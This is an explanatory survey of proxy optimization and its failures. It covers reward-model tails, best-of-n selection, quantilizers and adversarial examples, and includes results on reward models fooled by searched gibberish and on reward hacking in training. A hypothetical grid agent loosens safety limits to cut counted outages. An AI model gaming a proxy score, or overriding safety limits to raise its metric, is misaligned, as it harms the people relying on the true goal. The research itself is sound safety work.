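Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had heavy tails.

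Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama answers. A system that used this sequence in 1% of its answers would raise its average score by only about 0.02, while its KL divergence from Llama would be 13 nats. Best-of-n would need more than a million draws to diverge that much. The search therefore found none of the enormous scores, reachable with little divergence, that make a KL penalty fail.

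Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are also light-tailed, but they don't prove it, and they don't guarantee that optimization is safe. Other experiments had already found that true value fell as optimization increased. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of true value.

To measure the effect of selection, Gui and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in two sets of math problems, then had four reward models score the answers. When the reward models could see the question, none of them produced a clear decline in correctness as n, the number of answers to select from, grew. When they could see only the answer, one reward model produced a clear decline on the harder problem set, where correctness peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline was no longer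 statistically clear when the researchers masked the question instead of removing it, which suggests that the unfamiliar input format caused most of it.

They also examined public collections of answers covering five tasks and 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines were rare, and all occurred in code generation. These collections had only 32 answers per prompt, so they can't show what would happen with thousands of draws.

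*Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes a method that estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt from the scores of the sampled answers, then adjusts how strongly to favor the highest-scoring ones. The estimate is noisy if it uses only the few highest scores, but if it uses many more, it starts to reflect ordinary answers instead of the tail.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the damage from a bad proxy without knowing anything about its errors. Her *quantilizer*, summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might contain the actions a person would probably take, weighted by probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole base distribution,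 and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

A quantilizer's guarantee resembles the factor-of-n limit. Actions outside the top fraction q get probability zero, and the others become at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows how harmful each action is. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer takes an action that people take once in a billion times at most once in ten million times.

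Best-of-100 can also multiply expected harm by at most 100, but the quantilizer gets a higher expected proxy score. On a bell curve, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100 draws. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit has a higher expected score.

In exchange, the quantilizer gives up everything outside the ordinary range of the base distribution. In the 10,000-feature example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 scores 2.67, while directed search scores 50. If the base distribution consists of human actions, the quantilizer will almost never find a solution that no human would have thought of, however good it is.

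Choosing q is also hard, as Gans's three outputs show. At q = 0.5 the quantilizer picks A 96% of the time, for an expected quality of 0.88, which is higher than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. At q = 0.1 expected quality falls to 0.80, and at q = 0.02 the quantilizer always picks C and expected quality is 0.4. The expected proxy score rises each time q is lowered. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection, describing q as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned but also increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from.

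The guarantee is worthless if the base distribution isn't safe enough. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might cause one every time. The guarantee is also weak when ordinary actions have large effects in both directions. Suppose the base distribution does 1,000 units of harm and 1,001 units of good on average, for a small net benefit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do up to 10,000 units of harm on average, without a matching increase in good.

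Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this condition precise. He splits true value into the proxy and everything the proxy omits, and assumes that human demonstrators do acceptably well on the omitted part on average. If the value of the omitted part has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. Without an upper limit, the demonstrators' average might be acceptable only because rare, very good outcomes offset disastrous ones. The quantilizer could then select the disastrous outcomes without the very good ones that offset them, so it has no guarantee.

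Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real goal was to travel forward and stay upright. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three games and did badly at the real goal, while the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in the hopping game, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

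Repeated decisions weaken the protection further, for both quantilizers and best-of-n. If a developer draws 100 complete texts and keeps the best, no text becomes more than 100 times as likely. But if the developer builds a ten-sentence text by drawing 100 candidates for each sentence and keeping the best each time, a particular text can become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. If each sentence does its own damage and the damage adds up, the total expected damage is still at most 100 times that of the base distribution. That limit fails when the harm comes from combining the sentences, as with instructions in which every step is harmless by itself.

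## Why does a learned score fail on inputs that a search constructs?

Developers usually learn a score from inputs that people have already labeled or measured. They adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on average. A network trained this way can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be badly wrong about the input that a search for the highest score finds.

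Engineers meet this problem when they try to improve a design using only records of past experiments, a task called *offline optimization*. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. The engineer trains a network to predict the measured performance of the recorded designs, then repeatedly changes a design to raise the prediction. If workable designs are only a small fraction of all possible inputs, the search tends to leave them behind and end at a design that performs poorly or couldn't exist, but for which the network predicts excellent performance. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still calls this the key difficulty, because the data may barely cover the region where the best designs lie.

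### Small errors on average, large errors at the maximum

In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels of the images are blank, with a brightness of zero. Suppose a simple classifier scores how much an image looks like a 3 by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a learned weight and adding up the results. Training starts from random weights and adjusts each one in proportion to its pixel's brightness, so the corner weights keep their random starting values. These random weights cause no errors on the training images, or on new images from the same source, because a blank pixel adds nothing to the score.

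Suppose that 100 corner pixels have leftover weights, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. A search for the highest score turns on the 50 pixels with positive weights, which raises the score by 5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image is a 3, this raises a probability of 50% to 99.3%. The search turns on those pixels because doing so raises the score, so this can happen without anyone knowing that the corners are a weak spot or wanting to fool the classifier.

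Training generally penalizes errors in proportion to how often they occur. If a region contains one in a trillion natural inputs, an error there adds a trillionth of its size to the average error, and a dataset of a million examples almost certainly contains nothing from that region. The network's scores there depend on its starting weights and on how it extends patterns from elsewhere. Some of these scores will be too high and others too low, but a search for the maximum ends up at the ones that are too high.

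Picking the top scorer from a fixed list also favors overestimates, but errors measured on ordinary candidates roughly predict how large the winner's error will be. Those measurements don't predict the error on inputs that a search constructs outside the range of ordinary ones.

Computer security researchers study the same failure with a real attacker. They use the term *adversarial example* for an input designed to cause a mistake. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains that test accuracy assumes new inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the training data. An attacker can break both assumptions by searching for one unusual input that works and sending it repeatedly. If the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attack and usually wins. If the defender has to fix the classifier first, defense is extremely difficult. A developer who trains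 a reward model, freezes it and then optimizes against it puts the reward model in the same position as the defender who goes first, even though nobody is attacking it.

### Why many small changes add up

The earlier design with 10,000 features reached an enormous score although no single feature was unusual. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain why image classifiers are easy to fool. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have an average size of m. Changing every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically changes by only about εm√n. The deliberate change therefore has about √n times the effect, which is 28 times for a digit image with 784 pixels and almost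 390 times for a 224 × 224 color image with three values per pixel.

Designers build neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction that most reduced the classifier's accuracy, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much. In their example with GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on photographs, a shift of about the smallest step in an ordinary image file changed the network's answer.

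Random changes to an input hardly reveal the problem. A digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of images that had been altered to fool it. After training on images with random noise of the same size, it still misclassified 86% or 90% of the altered images, depending on the type of noise.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes this explanation and argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data, however many dimensions there are. In its two-dimensional example, infinitely many straight lines separate the two classes of images perfectly, but some pass so close to the images that a small change can carry an image across. The failure therefore does not require many dimensions, but having more of them gives a search more directions that the data did not constrain and lets it go further without any single change looking odd.

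### Picking and constructing with the same score

A direct test is to use one scorer both to pick the best of many existing inputs and to guide the construction of a new one. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) did this with individual units of image-recognition networks. One was from an early network, CaffeNet, and was an output unit trained to detect goldfish. To construct images, an evolutionary algorithm varied the input to an image generator and kept the variations that the unit scored highly, over 500 generations of 20 images each.

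| Method | Images scored | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking from a random sample of photos | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| Picking from the whole photo collection | 1.4 million | 40.55 |
| Constructing images | 10,000 | 72.42 |

Scoring about 140 times as many photos raised the best score by only 10 points. The best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of photos scored, and at that rate matching the constructed image would take about ten trillion photos, if any photo could match it. The constructed image scored 32 points higher than the best photo, which was of a goldfish. An image can hardly look more like a goldfish than a clear photo of one does, so most of those 32 points probably had little to do with the unit's task.

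Xiao and Kreiman repeated the comparison with 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks. Constructed images generally beat the best of the 1.4 million photos, except in the earliest tested layer of two networks.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to maximize a classifier's confidence that they belonged to a given class. In fewer than 50 generations, they produced images that a digit classifier labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence, but that looked nothing like digits to people.

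It was harder to fool a version of AlexNet, a leading network of 2012 that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. When evolutionary search changed pixels one by one, the network's median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. When the search evolved regular patterns instead, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural photos. Gradient search also produced mostly unrecognizable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

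The researchers had hoped to produce recognizable pictures, not to fool the network. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had shown that the same kind of pattern-based method could draw such pictures, which they bred by choosing the images they liked. In the researchers' experiment, the network did the scoring instead of people. It had learned only to tell classes apart, so evolution needed to supply only the features that distinguish one class from another. An image that the network labeled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but no starfish. Some of the other images did resemble their class once people knew the class, and a university art museum accepted a selection for a competition.

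### Images built for a monkey's neurons

Constructed images can also score higher than natural ones when the score is a living neuron's firing rate. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a brain region that responds to complex shapes such as faces. They showed a monkey 40 synthetic images, measured how strongly a neuron or small group of neurons fired at each, kept the ten best, and bred 30 new ones. A session ran for up to 250 generations over one to three hours, with natural images mixed in for comparison.

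In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the session, nearly always by growing stronger. The strongest responses to synthetic and natural images differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of them. The exception was a site that responded slightly more to photos of an animal caretaker in a mask and gown. A full session included several thousand synthetic images, so some of their advantage may come from the number of attempts.

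The experiments show only that the images a visual system responds to most strongly need not be among the ones it normally sees. A strong response to a strange image isn't a mistake in the way that calling static a lion is, because a neuron's firing rate has no correct answer to compare it with. The evolved images also weren't arbitrary. The image evolved for a neuron that preferred faces had something like a face in one half, and an image's similarity to the evolved ones helped predict how strongly a neuron would respond to it.

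### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent reward models still fail in this way. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to produce meaningless text that two reward models would score highly. One of these reward models had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The training used only the reward models' scores, not their internal workings. For comparison, the researchers also scored random gibberish and answers written by GPT-5.

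| Text | Average score, top-ranked reward model (Llama-based) | Average score, second reward model (Qwen-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Gibberish found by search, first version | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Gibberish found by search, second version | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The reward models correctly gave low scores to random gibberish, and selecting the best of several samples didn't change that. With the top-ranked reward model, choosing the best of eight random sequences raised the average score only from −3.42 to −2.33. The second version of the search produced 800 texts, all of which outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the search produced repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages. That text scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's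 story.

The failure can also be hard to spot from nearby inputs. In the first version, the researchers scored shortened versions of the texts. The average score stayed below GPT-5's at lengths up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to over 30 when they restored the last 256 tokens.

Ordinary training against a reward model doesn't necessarily find inputs on which the reward model fails. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately overtrained a language model, training it for three times as long as gave the best results. Across three leading reward models, human judges disagreed with 18% to 24% of the reward model's preferences for the overtrained model's answer. In a related test, many of the overtrained model's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. They also searched specifically for errors, looking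 for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Human judges disagreed with the reward model in 79% to 100% of those cases.

A search for high scores may therefore miss the scorer's worst errors. Zhang and colleagues maximized only the score and still produced nonsense, but their search worked on scrambled text from the start and had no penalty for moving away from its starting point. Ordinary training starts with a model that already writes sensible answers, and many real improvements may be close to that starting point. How bad the result is depends on where the search starts and how far it goes, as well as on the scorer.

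The three reward models that Bukharin and colleagues tested had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Bad answers that scored highly on one model seldom did so on another, which suggests averaging several scorers, but this helps only partly. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged three image networks, an evolutionary search still found images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Disagreement among scorers is also a better sign of low quality for some answers than for others. In one of Bukharin and colleagues' tests, it correlated strongly with quality among answers found by the error search (−0.70), but hardly at all among ordinary answers (−0.05).

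### Training the scorer on what the search finds

The main remedy is to construct inputs that the scorer gets wrong, label them correctly, and train on them. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the digit classifier, its error rate on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81%.

Nguyen and colleagues added the unrecognizable images to the training data as a separate class, with mixed results. For photographs, one round of retraining cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88% to 12%. For digits, evolution still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after each of 15 rounds. The researchers suspected that networks learn to distinguish the evolved patterns from photographs more easily than from simple pen strokes.

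Retraining on constructed inputs worked better for reward models than for the digit classifier. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of answers to the training data, each with a constructed answer marked as the worse one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their search no longer found successful attacks. Developers could then train a language model against the new reward model for about three times as many steps before *reward hacking* began, meaning that the score rose in ways that did not serve the true value. The best quality reached in training improved only slightly, so the benefit was mostly a larger safety margin. The whole process used three times as much computation as standard training.

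Passing such a test shows only that one kind of search fails. Bukharin and colleagues' search depends on two reward models disagreeing, so it can miss bad answers that both overrate. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on their gibberish as a defense but did not try it. Tests of image classifiers have the same limit, according to Goodfellow, because a cleverer attack can always lower the accuracy that a defense appears to have. The strongest defenses of that time also made classifiers worse on ordinary images, and one was worth using only if at least 7% of inputs were adversarial. A developer who plans to optimize hard against a score can expect at least that share.

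Trabucco and colleagues address this failure during training. While their network learns from recorded designs, their method runs short searches against it, lowering its predictions for the designs the searches reach and raising them for the recorded ones. The final search takes the same number of steps as those in training, so that it stays where the predictions are cautious. This method did best on four of seven design problems, which included robot bodies and superconducting materials. If the predictions are too cautious, however, the search never leaves the recorded designs and so can't improve on them.

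### Keeping the search among realistic images

Another remedy restricts what the search can construct without changing the scorer. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared searches through two image generators. BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects, while DeePSim, the type of generator that Xiao and Kreiman used, mostly makes textures without whole objects. In convolutional networks, a standard type of image-recognition network, the search through DeePSim reached higher scores at every layer tested, even the final layer, which classifies the object in the picture. So these networks still give their highest scores to images that don't look like objects.

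Neurons in two monkeys gave a more varied picture. The researchers counted a search as successful if it clearly raised a neuron's firing rate.

| Brain area, from early to late in visual processing | Successful searches, textures | Successful searches, realistic objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

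In the last of these areas, the two searches also ended at about the same firing rate. Restricting the search to realistic images therefore barely lowered the top score there, but it ruled out the highest scores in V1 and in the artificial networks.

The realism comes from the generator, however, not the scorer. At one site in the posterior inferior temporal cortex, the BigGAN search ended with a birdlike creature on grass and the DeePSim search with a curved brown surface. Both images produced about the same response, apparently because the bird's neck contained the same curved edge. Someone who saw only the first image might conclude that the site detects birds. If the score were a proxy for "contains a bird", the restricted BigGAN search would have hidden the score's error by returning a picture that happened to contain a bird.

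The restriction excludes real scenes as well as nonsense. When Wang and Ponce had each generator reproduce random photographs, BigGAN did much worse than DeePSim and tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

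## What happens to the things of value that a proxy leaves out?

Suppose a parent picks the school with the highest math scores out of a thousand. If math scores are unrelated to how much music a school teaches, that school probably teaches about an average amount of music. Similarly, in Lewis's model of wealth, the most intelligent people were average in conscientiousness.

Suppose instead that the principal can change the timetable. The school has 30 teaching hours a week, and the principal's only instruction is to raise the math score. Music takes up hours that could go to math and adds nothing to the score, so the principal, despite having nothing against music, keeps moving hours to math until no music is left.

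The computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as a general hazard of optimization in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Russell wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as in the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

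### Why the missing feature falls to its minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the idea into a mathematical model. A state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each *feature*, or thing people care about. Each amount has a lower bound. A cost function gives the resources that a state uses, and only states within a fixed budget are possible. People can't list everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The rest are the *unmentioned features*.

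Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true value, proxy score and cost all vary continuously, and that each rises whenever any feature it depends on rises. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state.

To see why, suppose the final state left some unmentioned feature above its lower bound. The robot could lower that feature slightly, which would free up resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to improve a feature that the proxy does include, which would raise the score, so it hadn't finished optimizing. The same argument applies to every unmentioned feature and to any method of optimization.

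Their main example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

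| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process increases true value, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. The second half loses more than the first half gained. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, true value also rose, leveled off and then fell below its starting level, whichever two features they put in the proxy.

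The proof assumes that every feature uses up some of the budget. This often fails for part of a feature's range. If an hour of sport a week helps pupils concentrate, cutting it would lower the math score, so the principal would keep it. A maximizer preserves a feature that the proxy leaves out as long as the feature helps raise the proxy. The principal would still cut a second hour of sport that the pupils enjoyed but that did nothing for their math.

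Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every unmentioned feature at its minimum might still be the best one available. Whether optimizing the proxy does harm depends on how much those features matter compared with what the robot gains by giving them up.

### When does it do harm?

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth works through a case with only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best possible state splits the budget evenly, with both features at 3.32 and a true value of 6.64.

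Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone, and the world starts at (3, 3) with a true value of 6. The maximizer can first use the unspent budget to raise happiness to 3.58 without changing beauty. After that, it can raise happiness further only by reducing beauty.

| Beauty remaining | Most happiness the budget allows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
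| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the maximizer gives it up anyway because the proxy gives no weight to beauty. The world ends at (4.25, 0), which is clearly worse than where it started. If the world had started at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, the same end state would have been a small improvement.

 

Picking from a list can also reduce beauty when resources are limited. Suppose someone draws states uniformly at random from those the budget allows and keeps the one with the most happiness. The chosen state's beauty averages about 1.9 with one draw, 1.3 with ten, 0.7 with a hundred and 0.3 with a thousand. An ignored feature therefore stays near its average only if it doesn't compete with the proxy for resources, or if the candidates are far from the resource limit. The most intelligent people in Lewis's model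 stayed average in conscientiousness because the two traits don't compete for resources there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition for much greater harm, which they call compactness. It holds if, for any level of true value, however low, moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either over budget or below that level. They prove that, under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −100, the maximizer would take it there to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and true value would end at −95.7.

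On the NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a peer reviewer's summary of the theorem is roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The meta-review also recorded doubts about how well the results apply to real systems.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the two-feature example, yet the optimization improves a world that starts at (2, 2). Beauty can't fall below zero in that example, which limits the damage. The theorem shows only that the optimization would make things worse if beauty's minimum were low enough.

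Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any measure of true value that has a lower bound, and optimizing a proxy can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose an S-shaped curve converts x + y into a number between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its rank, and the maximizer still ends in the same bad corner. But the condition now fails, because no state's value can fall below zero, however far its features drop.

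Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every state with the highest possible true value has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to the best state.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

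The two-feature example always satisfies Minimal Balance. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at (3, 3), since the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25, but not if it starts at (2, 2). Neither condition requires an exact scale of value. For Actual Balance, it is enough to rank states as better or worse than the present one.

Given the first theorem, assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the predicted harm. The condition is still useful because it turns a general worry into a question about particular features: whether gains elsewhere could make up for losing all of one. For breathable air, they clearly could not. People could reasonably disagree about a school's music lessons. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department can accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but if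 significance falls to its minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

The size of the loss also matters, since finding out what people really value can take a lot of resources. In the two-feature example, maximizing happiness instead of true value yields 2.4 units less value than the best possible state. Measuring beauty is worthwhile if it uses up less value than that. A rough measurement might be enough to enforce a minimum. If beauty had to stay at 2 or more, the maximizer would end at (4, 2), which is worth as much as the starting point of (3, 3).

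These theorems describe only where optimization ends up, not when harm occurs. A system that stops early may do only good, as the first row of the table shows. Neth accepts this limitation because describing the short run would require further assumptions about how the optimizer moves. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other agents, and the premise that AI systems maximize a utility function is controversial.

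### Including every feature but weighting them wrongly

A designer might avoid the first theorem by including every feature in the proxy, but could still weight them wrongly. Maximizing such a proxy leads to a state on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the features can't grow or shrink without limit, the worst such proxy leads to the worst state on that frontier.

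In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction matter. Some proxies that rise with both will still lead the system to serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely.

In Neth's two-feature example, the frontier is the curve from (0, 4.25) to (4.25, 0), and its worst points are the two ends. How close the maximizer gets to an end depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose the proxy is wx + y, where the correct value of w is 1.

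| Weight on happiness (w) | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness reduces the true value by less than 3%. The designer would have to overweight happiness by a factor of 19 to do as much damage as leaving beauty out. Including a feature with a rough weight can therefore be much safer than omitting it. This depends on the curved budget, under which each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. If the two always traded one for one, even a slightly larger weight on happiness would lead the maximizer to give up all the beauty, which would do harm if people wanted some of each.

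Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The same caution applies to another of their results, about proxies that agree with true value almost everywhere. In a railway example, two switches have four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. A proxy can match human values exactly on the other three and still give the crash its highest score. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an error on just one of them can give a crash the highest score. Whether a designer can rule out such errors depends partly on how much information they can supply.

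### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate a minimum for that information. In their model, a designer gives an AI agent a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

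Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or about what people want is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there. An agent that understands its environment perfectly but pursues a random goal is far more dangerous, because it would skillfully rearrange the world into something people have no use for. A result is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values these two agents would produce. Marklund and colleagues assume that the gap between those values is large, which the robot example supports but does not prove.

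Their first theorem gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about true value, measured in bits. (One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.)

bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D

Here a is the *attainability* of the easiest outcome to bring about: the chance that a capable agent could produce exactly that outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how much better the proxy has to do than a random goal. It is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability slightly above the average value a random goal achieves.

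A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Each outcome is randomly safe or unsafe, and randomly attainable or not. The designer ranks the outcomes without knowing which are attainable. The agent knows, and takes the highest-ranked attainable outcome. If only one outcome in a billion is attainable, the agent will typically go about a billion places down the ranking to find one. The designer can't predict where the agent will stop, so nearly all of those billion outcomes have to be safe.

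Marklund and colleagues prove the bound in this case by sorting the outcomes at random into a billion groups, only one of which turns out to be attainable. The designer needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. The groups are independent, so information about one doesn't help with any other, and the bits required for each add up.

If one outcome in a million is safe, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome 90% of the time, D is about 17.5 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy has to contain at least 17.5 billion bits of information about what people want, or about 2.2 gigabytes. That is a lot for people to supply through ratings, but not an impossible amount.

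Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for a realistic case, an AI agent that maintains a company's software. An outcome here is the complete record of everything the agent will observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one. If one record in a million is safe, finding a safe one takes about 20 bits, however long the records are. The larger estimate could still be right if a record is safe only when every part of it is, because the share of safe records then shrinks exponentially with their length.

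The theorem covers every feature the proxy omits, because it applies regardless of why an outcome is bad. In another of their examples, an AI agent manages the software for an electricity grid, and the proxy counts outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this mistake after noticing it, but there are too many possible mistakes to list in advance.

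### Do outcomes have independent values?

The bound relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A designer who approves of one record would then learn nothing about another that differs by a single character. Real preferences don't work this way, and neither do reward models, which learn from a limited number of examples and usually score similar new answers sensibly. The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good.

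Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation and partly address it by sorting outcomes into groups. They assume that all outcomes in a group have the same value and that the values of different groups are independent. The agent can then generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The same formula holds, except that a is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the group that is easiest to reach.

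This could make the requirement much smaller, because reaching any member of a group is easier than reaching one exact outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that it probably doesn't help much. Similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so Marklund and colleagues consider the extreme case where an environment makes either all the outcomes in a group attainable or none of them. In that case, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the multiplier stays in the millions or billions.

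At the opposite extreme, each of the billion outcomes in a group has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them about 63% of the time. The multiplier falls from a billion to about 1.6, and the requirement in the toy case falls from 17.5 billion bits to about 28.

Which extreme is closer to the truth depends on why outcomes are unattainable. The software agent can rarely bring about one exact record, because it can't control what every user will type. But it can usually bring about one of the many equally good records that differ only in wording or timing, so the second extreme seems more realistic for such details. The first extreme fits outcomes that share an obstacle. For example, if a drug doesn't work, every future in which it cures a disease is unattainable.

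The bound also becomes very small if the agent can almost always reach one group of safe outcomes, for instance by shutting itself down. A designer could then make the agent safe, though useless, with very little information by giving that group the highest score. So the theorem is a serious warning about objectives that cover a vast range of unrelated outcomes, but it doesn't establish that a safe objective is unattainable for any particular system. It also applies to agents that keep maximizing a fixed objective as they act. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often deploy systems after training has ended, and leave open when such systems behave as if they were still optimizing.

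### Limiting the optimization or changing the proxy

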